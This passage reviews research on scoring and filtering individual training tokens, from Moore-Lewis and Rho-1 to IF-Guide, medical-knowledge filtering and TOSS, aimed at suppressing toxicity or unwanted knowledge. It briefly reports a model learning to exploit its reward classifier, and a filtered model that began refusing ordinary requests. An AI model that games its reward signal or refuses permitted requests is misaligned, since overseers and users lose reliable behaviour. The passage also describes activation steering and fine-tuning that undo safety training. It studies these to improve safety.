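Researchers compared language models to choose training text long before GeDi and DExperts. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, wanted a model of European Parliament speeches, but had only 48 million tokens of speeches and 3.4 billion tokens of news. They trained one model on the speeches and another on a random sample of the news, then scored every news sentence with both:

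score = cross-entropy under the speech model − cross-entropy under the news model

A sentence's cross-entropy is its average loss per word, so the score is the negative of the average log-ratio of its words. A low score means the sentence resembles a speech. Moore and Lewis kept the sentences that scored below a threshold.

They justify the score with Bayes' rule. Suppose that some of the news sentences are just like sentences from speeches. The probability that a given sentence is one of them is

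P(speech-like | sentence) = P(sentence | speeches) × P(speech-like) / P(sentence | news)

The share of the news that is speech-like is the same for every sentence, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Because that share is unknown, Moore and Lewis chose the threshold that gave the best model of speeches. The denominator of their score is a model of the whole news collection, whereas GeDi compares two opposite classes, so their score includes every difference between speeches and news. A similar mix of differences hurt the anti-expert-only version of DExperts, but Moore and Lewis wanted to measure all of them.

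Dividing the log-ratio by sentence length was essential. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, its correlation with length was −0.92 before division and 0.04 after. Most news sentences don't resemble speeches, so a typical word lowers the sum slightly, and longer sentences tend to have lower sums. Selecting by the undivided sum favoured very short sentences and was not significantly better than random selection. A toxicity filter that summed its scores could similarly miss an insult in a long, mostly harmless document, because the harmless words' scores could outweigh the insult's.

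A model trained on the 7% of the news that scored best using two models had a perplexity of 101 on new speeches, compared with 135 for a model trained on all of the news. Scoring sentences with the speech model alone again worked less well, giving a perplexity of 124 at best while keeping 36% of the news.

*Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) criticises the method for treating the two collections as opposite ends of a single spectrum. If both came from the same source, every sentence would score zero. That score would correctly indicate that neither collection was the more likely source of a sentence, but it couldn't be used to rank sentences for training.

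### Excess loss in Rho-1

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, applied the same kind of comparison to single tokens during pretraining. Their method has three steps:

1. They train a reference model on a small collection of curated text.
2. The reference model computes the loss of every token in a much larger corpus.
3. The main model computes its own loss for every token in a batch, and the method subtracts the reference loss to get the excess loss. The main model then trains only on the tokens with the highest excess loss, which make up 60% or 70% of the batch.

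This is a form of loss masking. Since a loss is minus a log-probability,

excess loss = log P(token | preceding text, reference) − log P(token | preceding text, main model)

This is a log-ratio with the model being trained in the denominator. In the main experiments, the reference and the main model start from the same base model, so the first scores measure how much the curated text raised each token's probability. The scores then change as the main model learns.

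Suppose a web page contains the words "Taking the derivative". The reference model gives "derivative" a probability of 0.50, for a loss of 0.69, and the main model gives it 0.05, for a loss of 3.00. The excess loss is 2.30, so the main model will almost certainly train on the word. If the main model's probability later rises to 0.45, its loss falls to 0.80 and the excess loss to 0.11. The word may then fall below the cut-off, even though the reference model hasn't changed.

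A token can have a low excess loss because both models already predict it well, as with "the" in this phrase, or because neither can predict it, as with the number of posts a forum member has written. If both models give that number a probability of 0.0005, its loss is 7.6 under each and its excess loss is zero. Selecting tokens by ordinary loss would rank the number near the top.

Lin, Gou and colleagues say that the formula is mathematically identical to the one in RHO-LOSS, an earlier method from 2022 that selects whole examples for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. RHO-LOSS trains its reference model on a random sample of held-out data, so a high score mainly identifies examples that a model can still learn from. When the reference model is trained on curated text, the score also favours the kind of text that the researchers chose.

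### Results, and the role of the curated text

Lin, Gou and colleagues got the idea from tracking the loss of individual tokens as they trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. The loss fell clearly for only 26% of tokens. It stayed low for 51%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%.

They then compared ordinary training with Rho-1 on the same web pages. Rho-1's reference model was trained on 500 million tokens of curated mathematics. The table shows the average accuracy on nine mathematics tests.

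| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Rho-1 | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 13.4 | 21.6 | 38.1 | 60% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 52.0 | 55.8 | 66.2 | 70% |

The gains are large, but the ordinary models' training did not use the curated text, even indirectly. GPT models generated some of that text, including MetaMath, a collection of questions rewritten from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, which are two of the nine tests. A fairer baseline would add the curated text to the ordinary training data.

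Two other results suggest that much of the gain came from this text. In one experiment, the reference model was trained on the mathematical web pages instead. The average on six of the tests rose from 21.5 to only 24.8, whereas the TinyLlama model in the table averages 44.1 on the same six. The comparison isn't exact, because this experiment selected the tokens that the reference model predicted well rather than selecting by excess loss. In the other experiment, the researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model on the same 69,000 worked solutions and let them use tools. Rho-1's lead was then 6.2 points for TinyLlama and 2.7 points for Mistral.

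Rho-1 also helped outside mathematics. The researchers trained TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, using a reference model trained on instructions and answers. TinyLlama's average score over 15 tests was 6.8 points higher than with ordinary training, with the largest gains in code and mathematics.

A small reference model was much less useful for a larger main model. With TinyLlama as the reference model for Llama-2-7B, the average mathematics score rose only from 43.5 to 44.4. DExperts, by contrast, worked about as well with small experts as with large ones.

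### Later tests and successors

Rho-1 gave no benefit in an independent test. In *ESLM*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on general text. Average accuracy on nine tests was 38.53% with Rho-1 and 38.52% with ordinary training. This shows that selecting by excess loss doesn't always help. It doesn't contradict the results of Lin, Gou and colleagues, who started from pretrained models and used curated text close to their tests, whereas the *ESLM* models were small and learned from very little text.

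Bal and colleagues' method, ESLM, needs no reference model. It first discards whole sequences that are easy for the model, then trains on the remaining tokens with the highest loss or the greatest uncertainty. The two versions averaged 39.4% and 39.0%. The published error margins imply a standard error of about 0.9 points for the difference between two methods, so ESLM's lead over ordinary training may be due to chance.

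ESLM has no reference model, so it can't make the distinction that Rho-1 makes. Its loss-based version would tend to select a forum member's post count, because that number has a high loss. It would probably also select rare slurs, so high loss is a poor guide for reducing toxicity. Bal and colleagues themselves warn that badly calibrated token filters could underrepresent minority language or reinforce social biases.

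Selecting tokens doesn't make training much faster either. At 124 million parameters, ordinary training took 5.3 hours to reach a target loss, ESLM took 9.9 to 11.7 hours, and Rho-1 took nearly twice as long as ESLM. *Rho-1* counts 40% fewer training tokens for TinyLlama, but the model still processes the masked ones as context. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that only the final layer does less work, a negligible saving in a very large model. *Unlocking Full Efficiency of Token Filtering in Large Language Model Training* (2025) tries to extend the saving to earlier layers. When the researchers simply removed the masked tokens from those layers while using standard memory-saving software, the loss did not converge.

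Other successors apply similar ideas to fine-tuning. *ssToken* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for needing an additional reference model, whose quality strongly affects the selection, and for considering only the loss. It replaces the reference model with a score based on the model being trained and adds a measure of meaning. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) computes the difference in loss between two models for each token, but combines these differences to select whole examples, as Moore and Lewis selected whole sentences.

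The benefit of strict selection may also shrink as models grow. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked whole documents by their similarity to benchmark tasks. The best share of documents to keep rose from 3% when training used 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to 30% when it used 10²³. Larger models apparently learn more from text only loosely related to the tasks. Lin, Gou and colleagues tested models of at most 7 billion parameters and suggested that very large models might learn to concentrate on useful text without help.

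This trend may not apply to harmful text, because a toxic comment is still toxic even if a model can learn more from it. In experiments on removing knowledge of a subject, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that filtering became more effective with scale.

### Token weights for long texts

In the long-context experiment by Helm and colleagues, a token scores highly if a longer context changes its probability a lot. In a passage from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the character Melquíades is named for the first time in 10,000 tokens. The first piece of his name, "Mel", scores 1.08 because the longer context makes it easier to predict. The last piece, "ades", scores almost zero because it is easy to predict with either context.

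The researchers compared sparse weights, which train only on the highest-scoring tokens, with the dense, mixed weights described earlier. The short-context scores came either from the model in training, with its context shortened, or from a frozen copy of the original Llama-3. The table's overall average covers two long-text tests and MMLU, the general-knowledge test.

| Weights | Source of short-context scores | Long-text average | MMLU | Overall average |
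|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | none | 67.1 | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Sparse, 20% of tokens | model in training | 68.5 | 60.2 | 65.7 |
| Dense | model in training | 67.6 | 62.9 | 66.0 |
| Sparse, 40% of tokens | frozen original | 67.7 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| Dense | frozen original | 67.1 | 63.1 | 65.8 |

When the frozen original model scored the tokens, sparse weights slightly improved long-text results without the drop on MMLU, because a frozen scorer can also give useful scores to the first 8,000 tokens of each text. All the models scored below the original Llama-3's 65.4 on MMLU, so extending the context caused some of the loss.

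Frozen scorers worked less well with Phi-2, a smaller model whose context grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. Helm and colleagues suspect that the model became too different from its scorer. The size of the scorer mattered less, since a 1-billion-parameter model could supply the dense weights for Llama-3 8B at least as well as the original.

The sign of the difference mattered more than any of these choices. Keeping only the tokens that the frozen model predicted better, as Rho-1 would with the original model as its reference, lowered the score on RULER, a test of using long texts, to 77.7. Equal weights gave 89.9 and the absolute difference gave 90.4. Keeping only the tokens that the long-context model predicted better gave 85.3 and reduced MMLU to 59.3. The same two models can therefore give helpful or harmful weights, depending on the formula. Toxicity weights would need to keep the sign,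 because the absolute difference would treat strong evidence for toxicity like strong evidence against it.

### From useful tokens to unwanted ones

All these methods select text that is useful to learn from, and their tests measure what the models can do. Rho-1 can discard many useful tokens by mistake with little effect on the model if the remaining 60% teach the same things. A toxicity score is used to suppress a behaviour, and if it misses a tenth of the insults, the model can still learn to insult people from those.

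In *Rho-1*, the loss on unselected tokens rose significantly during mathematical training, so leaving out a large part of a corpus can make that kind of text less likely, which is encouraging for suppression. Lin, Gou and colleagues list this as a possible drawback. They report seeing no harm such as bias, but their benchmarks don't measure bias or toxicity. They also discarded 40% of the tokens, much more than a toxicity filter would normally remove, so masking a few insults may have a much weaker effect.

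Rho-1's denominator changes during training, which would be a disadvantage for suppression. In the earlier example, "idiot" followed "You are a complete" 10% of the time in the training data, and the non-toxic model gave it a probability of 4%. With that model as the reference, the word's excess loss would start at log(0.04 / 0.10), or −0.92, and Rho-1 would probably mask it. But if training lowered the main model's probability to 2%, the excess loss would rise to +0.69. Rho-1 might then select the word and train the model to use it again.

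With a toxic reference model, masking the tokens with the highest excess loss instead of the lowest would avoid this reversal. The toxic model gave "idiot" a probability of 40%, so as the main model's probability fell from 10% to 2%, the word's excess loss would rise from 1.39 to 3.00 and it would stay masked. But the score would also flag "you" and other words that are more common in comments than on web pages, as the anti-expert-only version of DExperts did. The log-ratio between fixed toxic and non-toxic models stays at 2.30 for "idiot" however the main model changes, and most of the general features of comments cancel out.

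No published study appears to have used a toxic reference model to select pretraining tokens, or to have measured toxicity after selecting tokens by excess loss. Lin, Gou and colleagues suggest only that a reference model trained to emphasise helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness might produce a base model already aligned with those aims.

The closest experiment concerns fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's safety training. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) scores each token by the difference in loss between a safety-degraded model and one trained to be useful, then discards the tokens identified as harmful. The score has the same form as the DExperts log-ratio, with the degraded model as the anti-expert. Another version alternates between improving the degraded model and selecting tokens again. The paper reports that token selection balances safety and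 usefulness better than discarding whole examples, because harmful and useful tokens often occur in the same example. But a safety-degraded model may differ from one trained on toxic comments, and fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned the discarded words.

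## Per-token training on pretraining text with scores from other sources

Rho-1 leaves tokens out of the loss to make a model more capable. Two other studies scored every token of a pretraining corpus, one to suppress toxicity and the other to suppress medical knowledge. Their scores come from influence functions and a small classifier, not from class-conditional language models. But both studies trained models on the scored text, so they give some idea of how accurate token scores need to be and how training should treat the marked tokens.

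### Finding the tokens that promote toxicity

A token log-ratio measures how much more probable a token is in toxic text than in non-toxic text, but not whether training on that token would make a model more toxic. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's output would change if one piece of its training data had counted slightly more.

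Their method, IF-Guide, starts from a large set of toxic continuations. Each continuation has a gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make it more likely. Training on a token also moves the parameters, and if it moves them in a similar direction, learning the token promotes toxicity. The score is

score = (average toxic gradient − average non-toxic gradient)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the token's log-probability)

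H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to directions the parameters can move in without much effect on the loss on the rest of the training data. H is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so IF-Guide approximates it.

The continuations come from RealToxicityPrompts. Coalson and colleagues used about 20,000 that the classifier Detoxify scored above 0.75 and about 64,000 that it scored below 0.25. They subtracted the non-toxic gradient because documents with high influence were often full of punctuation and common words such as "the". The non-toxic expert in DExperts serves the same purpose.

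IF-Guide then selects tokens from the one-billion-token corpus. It sets a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed, and ranks documents by how many of these tokens they contain and how high the tokens' scores are. It goes down this ranking, marking each token above the threshold and one neighbour on either side, until it has marked 20 million tokens, or 2% of the corpus.

Including the neighbours lowered the toxicity probability of a model with 410 million parameters from 0.43 to 0.09. The version without neighbours could mark at most 10 million tokens, which might explain part of the gap. But with neighbours, marking only 5 million tokens in total reduced the probability to 0.28.

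Influence scores probably have the same problem as log-ratios with a word split into "id" and "iot". A model that already predicts "iot" well learns little from it, so the token's gradient is small. Marking neighbouring tokens too would cover both halves, but marking two on each side gave 0.45, no better than marking no neighbours. Coalson and colleagues suspect that the wider window covered too much harmless text. It would also reach the 20-million limit sooner, leaving more influential tokens unmarked.

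### Masking the tokens or penalising them

IF-Guide trains on the marked corpus with the loss

loss = −Σ log P(unmarked token) + λ × Σ log P(marked token)

Coalson and colleagues chose λ = 1, which gives every unmarked token a weight of 1 and every marked token a weight of −1. This is the simplest form of penalty training, and its loss has no minimum. Training worked at λ = 1, but at higher values it became unstable and the models repeated tokens endlessly.

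Coalson and colleagues chose a penalty because they had found removal insufficient. They trained Pythia-160M, then retrained it from scratch without the training examples that had the highest influence scores. Removing up to 10% of the examples reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the examples reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. They attribute the limited reductions to the remaining toxic text, which a model can still learn from.

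That experiment provides little evidence about removing well-chosen tokens, because the researchers removed whole examples and scored them without subtracting the non-toxic gradient. The appendix has a better test, in which they set λ to 0 for the 410-million-parameter model, which masks the loss on the same marked tokens.

| Treatment, Pythia-410M | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
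| Ordinary training | 0.575 | 20.80 |
| Removing examples that Detoxify flags | 0.334 | 20.60 |
| Masking the marked tokens (λ = 0) | 0.26 | 20.78 |
| Penalising the marked tokens (λ = 1) | 0.085 | 21.88 |

Masking 2% of the tokens achieved almost two thirds of the full reduction in toxicity without measurably harming perplexity. In theory, masking can fail because it doesn't lower a word's probability in a context that occurs only once. These models evidently generalised well enough from other contexts for masking to help a lot, though the penalty helped more.

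### IF-Guide against other methods

The main experiments trained four models from scratch and tested them on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic prompts. The Detoxify classifier scored their continuations for toxicity. The table shows results for Pythia-1B. The third column of figures comes from another classifier, trained to recognise implicit toxicity such as stereotypes.

| Method | Toxicity probability, all prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Implicit toxicity, all prompts | Perplexity | Last-word accuracy |
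|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.591 | 0.335 | 0.563 | 18.74 | 0.509 |
| Removing examples with listed words | 0.448 | 0.260 | 0.455 | 18.48 | 0.498 |
| Removing examples that Detoxify flags | 0.357 | 0.201 | 0.410 | 18.58 | 0.491 |
| DPO | 0.433 | 0.174 | 0.406 | 19.14 | 0.544 |
| RAD | 0.138 | 0.022 | 0.278 | – | 0.522 |
| IF-Guide | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.230 | 22.22 | 0.464 |
| IF-Guide with RAD | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.171 | – | 0.474 |

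The paper cites DExperts and GeDi but uses neither as a baseline. The most similar baseline is RAD (reward-augmented decoding), a steering method in which a fine-tuned GPT-2 rates the main model's most probable next tokens. IF-Guide did better than RAD on toxic prompts with all four models, but worse on non-toxic ones. The original DExperts experiment used only non-toxic prompts, so it isn't clear that IF-Guide would have beaten DExperts on those.

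IF-Guide uses Detoxify both to select the toxic continuations that define its influence scores and to evaluate the results, which favours the method. Toxicity probability fell by a factor of nine when measured with Detoxify, but by a factor of 2.4 with the other classifier. The shared classifier may not explain all of that difference, since implicit toxicity could be harder to suppress.

Larger models lost more fluency. Perplexity on non-toxic text rose by 4% for the smallest model, 19% for Pythia-1B and 29% for Llama-3.2-1B. Coalson and colleagues attribute this to the small training corpus. The penalty may also contribute, since a larger model has more capacity to keep lowering a loss that has no minimum. When the researchers instead applied the same loss to models that had already finished pretraining, toxicity probability fell by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3, and perplexity rose by at most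 0.5%.

They also argue that their models never learn toxic concepts, though one of their experiments suggests otherwise. To support the claim, they read off what the intermediate layers of their Pythia-1B model would predict, and toxic words never had an average probability above 0.004 in any layer. The ordinary model and one trained with DPO both favoured such words from about the tenth layer onwards. These two differed only in the last three layers, where DPO lowered the average probability from 0.16 to 0.13. In the conflicting experiment, they computed the average difference between their model's internal states on toxic and non-toxic prompts, then subtracted a multiple of it while the model wrote. All 1,000 prompts then led to at least one toxic continuation. The model had apparently learned to avoid toxic words without forgetting them, and someone with access to its weights could reverse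 that.

The paper doesn't report how well the models predict African-American English or harmless text about minorities. This is the most important omission, because toxicity scores are known to be biased against such text, and a penalty makes words wrongly marked as toxic less likely.

### Labelling medical tokens

A developer may also want a model that lacks some kind of knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

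They needed examples of medical tokens, and obtained them from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a language model's internal state at each token as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. Many of these features correspond to recognisable subjects. The procedure had three steps:

1. A language model described each of about 16,000 features of Gemma 2 9B, and another judged which descriptions were medical. After discarding unreliable descriptions, 600 features remained.
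2. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, at four or more standard deviations above their average.
3. A token next to a medical one also counted as medical if at least one of the features was active on it at all. The researchers repeated this step until no more tokens qualified.

The last step extends the label from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter". This is more selective than IF-Guide's fixed window because it stops where the medical features stop, a boundary that a log-ratio does not provide.

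Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled 8.2 million tokens and used them to train a small classifier. It has two language models with 224 million parameters each, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left, and a linear classifier that combines their internal states at each token. This lets it use the text on both sides of a token, which matters for a word like "virus", whose meaning may only become clear later in the sentence.

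On web pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 against the sparse autoencoder's labels. ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters, reached 0.812. Part of the advantage came from using larger language models and training them partly on medical papers, but an earlier version with two 61-million-parameter models and no extra medical text reached 0.880.

### Masking, removal and whole documents

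The study compares loss masking with removal, which also replaces each medical token in the text with a placeholder. Masking keeps the text coherent, but a model can still learn something about a medical word by using it to predict the harmless words that follow.

With removal, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering out whole medical documents instead gave a factor of about 30. In these experiments, compute grows with roughly the square of model size, so the factors correspond to unfiltered models with about 20 million and 330 million parameters. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million, so the figure of 7,000 probably involves some extrapolation.

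The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Scores in biology fell slightly, and scores in other subjects didn't change.

Token filtering did better than document filtering mainly because medical text is spread thinly across documents. About 77% of documents contained at least one medical token, but only half of the tokens in the documents flagged by a document classifier were medical. Filtering by document therefore discards much non-medical text and still misses many medical passages. Toxic words in a web corpus are probably spread even more thinly.

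Removal was also harder to undo than masking. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model. The model trained with removal needed about four times as many tokens as the one trained with masking.

Removal worked better than masking for later safety training, even though a model trained with masking has at least seen the masked words. After training to refuse medical questions, the model trained with removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the one trained with masking refused slightly less often. The model trained on filtered documents started refusing ordinary requests, but neither of these two did.

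Filtering also had to start early, since masking was about ten times less effective when it began after 40% of training. IF-Guide, by contrast, worked well on models that had finished pretraining. One would expect this difference if masking only prevents learning, whereas a penalty can reverse it.

### Noisy labels

Any toxicity score will make mistakes. Rathi and Radford tested how much these mistakes harm the result by flipping a random share of the classifier's decisions before training. Even without flips, the classifier disagrees with the sparse-autoencoder labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping a tenth of its decisions would raise that to about 19%. Filtering became much less effective as the error rate began to rise, but further errors made little difference once the rate was high.

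A lower threshold can compensate for a poor classifier. It marks more tokens, including many harmless ones, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from the remaining tokens. Rathi and Radford found that lowering the threshold improved the trade-off as models grew, although more aggressive filtering made every model somewhat worse at predicting non-medical text.

Lowering the threshold is riskier for toxicity. Random label flips affect all subjects alike, so a model that loses a random tenth of its harmless text still trains on every kind. A toxicity classifier's errors occur mainly in text that uses particular dialects or names particular groups. A lower threshold might therefore remove most of the harmless text about gay people, and a larger model couldn't make up for its absence from the training data.

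### Labels for whole sentences and documents

GeDi and DExperts learn from labels on whole comments. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that such coarse labels may be good enough for scoring single tokens. They had a language model label entire documents or sentences as medical or not, gave every token the label of its document or sentence, and trained token classifiers on these labels. The classifiers were only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. Language models trained on text filtered with these classifiers were also only slightly worse, though the gap widened with scale.

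This can work because errors in the labels partly cancel. The word "the" appears in both medical and non-medical documents, so a classifier can't learn to associate it with either, but "catheter" appears almost entirely in medical ones. The log-ratio in GeDi and DExperts relies on the same difference in frequency.

The classifier's simplicity probably helps too. A more powerful classifier that could see the whole document might learn to give every token the document's label, since that fits the training data. It would then have the same weakness as the running class probability, which rates "today" as toxic because it follows "idiot".

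Toxic comments are a harder case than medical documents because the document's label can be wrong for a larger share of the tokens. It might be wrong for about half the tokens in a medical document, while in a fifty-word comment with one insulting word, the label "toxic" is wrong for 98% of the words. Common insults should still stand out in a large collection of comments, but rarer toxic phrases might not.

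### Why medicine is an easier target than toxicity

Medical knowledge depends on specialised words and on facts that a model is unlikely to guess. If training never rewards a model for predicting "Clostridium botulinum", the model has little chance of naming the cause of botulism. An insult such as "You are a waste of space" needs no special knowledge, because a model must learn those words anyway and the harm comes from how they combine.

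Rathi and Radford explain that refusal training worked because their filtered model could recognise medical questions by the words it had never learned to predict. The model could not recognise toxic text this way, because it will have seen the same words in harmless contexts. They cite earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic text became worse at recognising toxicity.

Their own models had a similar weakness within medicine. Classifiers built on the filtered models' internal states could separate medical text from other text but did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease. This hardly matters for medicine, where the aim is to refuse both, but a model deployed to the public has to distinguish an insult from a report of one.

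The two aims also differ in what counts as success. Removing medical knowledge succeeds if the model can no longer answer medical questions correctly, even if it responds with nonsense. A model that responded with nonsense to insults or discussions of racism would be less toxic, but also less useful to people who moderate comments or want advice about harassment.

### The cost of scoring a corpus

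GeDi and DExperts both need two language-model passes over a text. So does the best classifier in Rathi and Radford's study, because it also consists of two language models.

As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token and about six to train on it. The table applies this rule to the scorers, including the smallest and largest experts that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for DExperts. The last column compares each scorer's computation per token with the computation needed to train a 1.8-billion-parameter model on the same token.

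| Scorer | Operations per token | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts with two GPT-2 Small models | 0.5 billion | 5% |
| Rathi and Radford's classifier | 0.9 billion | 8% |
| GeDi's guide, read under two labels | 1.4 billion | 13% |
| DExperts with two GPT-2 Large models | 3.1 billion | 28% |

The size of the models therefore matters more than the type of score. For a main model with 70 billion parameters, each of these shares would be below 1%. Fine-tuning two copies of GPT-2 on comments also takes much less compute than training two language models from scratch, as Rathi and Radford did.

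Influence functions take more compute because they require a gradient for every token. Coalson and colleagues needed 145 hours on one H100 GPU to score a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B. Using faster arithmetic and a smaller scorer, Pythia-160M, cut this to 7.5 hours. The smaller model's scores worked almost as well for training larger models. Two GPT-2 Small models could process the same billion tokens in about an hour and a half, even at a tenth of the GPU's peak speed.

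Developers can also score a fixed corpus once and reuse the scores in any number of training runs. The compute required for scoring is therefore not a good reason to avoid log-ratios.

### The closest experiments to a direct test

No published experiment appears to have trained a model, in pretraining or fine-tuning, using toxicity weights from class-conditional language models. Park and Rudzicz compared an ordinary model with one trained on toxic documents, but used the difference only for steering. Two other experiments come closer. One trains on token scores for toxicity, and the other uses a log-ratio as its score.

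Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, trained GPT-2 Large on its own continuations. Their method, TOLE, rewards each token according to how much it changes a classifier's estimate that the text is non-toxic:

reward = σ(P(non-toxic | text with the token) − P(non-toxic | text before it))

This is the change in the running class probability. The probability barely moves at "today" after "idiot", so the score correctly treats "today" as harmless. But the score differs from the log-ratio, which measures the change in log-odds. In the invented sentence from the beginning, "idiot" raises the probability of "toxic" from 0.77 to 0.985. If a second insult with the same log-ratio of 3.0 followed, it would add only another 0.014. TOLE would hardly penalise the second insult, whereas a weight based on the log-ratio would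 treat both insults alike.

Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same Jigsaw comments that were used to train DExperts. They found that an ordinary classifier of whole texts worked as well as one trained on unfinished texts. They also added noise to the rewards, because without it the model learned to exploit the classifier and the model's text became less varied.

On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, TOLE had a toxicity probability of 0.105, compared with 0.128 for DExperts and 0.217 for GeDi. The DExperts and GeDi figures are identical to those published in 2021, so the researchers apparently copied them. Jigsaw has retrained Perspective since then, which may account for some or all of TOLE's lead. On prompts for creative writing, GeDi had a lower toxicity probability (0.050) than TOLE (0.080).

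In a sentiment task, TOLE learned much more slowly when every token received the reward of its whole sentence. This supports scoring tokens separately, but TOLE trains on text that the model keeps generating, so the model can try alternatives to a bad word, which it couldn't do if it were trained on a fixed corpus.

The other experiment tested TOSS, the method from *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*. TOSS ranks all the tokens in a fine-tuning dataset by the log-ratio of their probability under a model fine-tuned on harmful answers to their probability under one fine-tuned on useful answers, then masks the top 10%. The dataset contained 90,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 22,000 harmful ones.

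The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each fine-tuned model's answers to those of a model trained on all the tokens, so 50% means no difference. These results are for models fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. SEAL discards whole examples. TOSS-Pro retrains the harmful model on the examples with the highest-scoring tokens.

| Method | Safety, Anthropic-HH | Safety, HEx-PHI | Usefulness, SlimOrca |
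|---|---|---|---|
| Masking random tokens | 52.5% | 65.0% | 48.0% |
| SEAL | 58.2% | 68.8% | 57.4% |
| TOSS | 88.8% | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| TOSS-Pro | 88.9% | 93.8% | 68.9% |

The result for random tokens on HEx-PHI is suspiciously high, and with Llama-2 it was 49%, so small differences in this table mean little, but TOSS's lead is too large to dismiss for that reason. Averaging the scores over each example and discarding whole examples worked much worse than masking single tokens. Masking the same share of every example also worked much worse, presumably because it left most of each harmful answer in place and removed good tokens from harmless ones.

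Both reference models were necessary. Using only the harmful model improved safety but sharply reduced usefulness, much as removing the non-toxic expert from DExperts made its text worse. Safety didn't improve with only the useful model.

However, the two reference models differ in more than harmfulness, because the harmful one was trained on conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot and the useful one on answers to ordinary tasks. The fine-tuning dataset mixed text from the same two kinds of source, so a score based only on the style of the provocative conversations would also have identified most of the harmful answers. DExperts reduces this problem by training both models on comments from one collection.

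TOSS also protects a different kind of behaviour, the starting model's refusal of harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning weakens this mostly through the first few tokens of each answer, where an agreement to help replaces a refusal. Masking just the first five tokens of every answer made the model safer but less useful. Many of the tokens that weaken refusal are therefore polite openings, which a score for toxic language is unlikely to mark.
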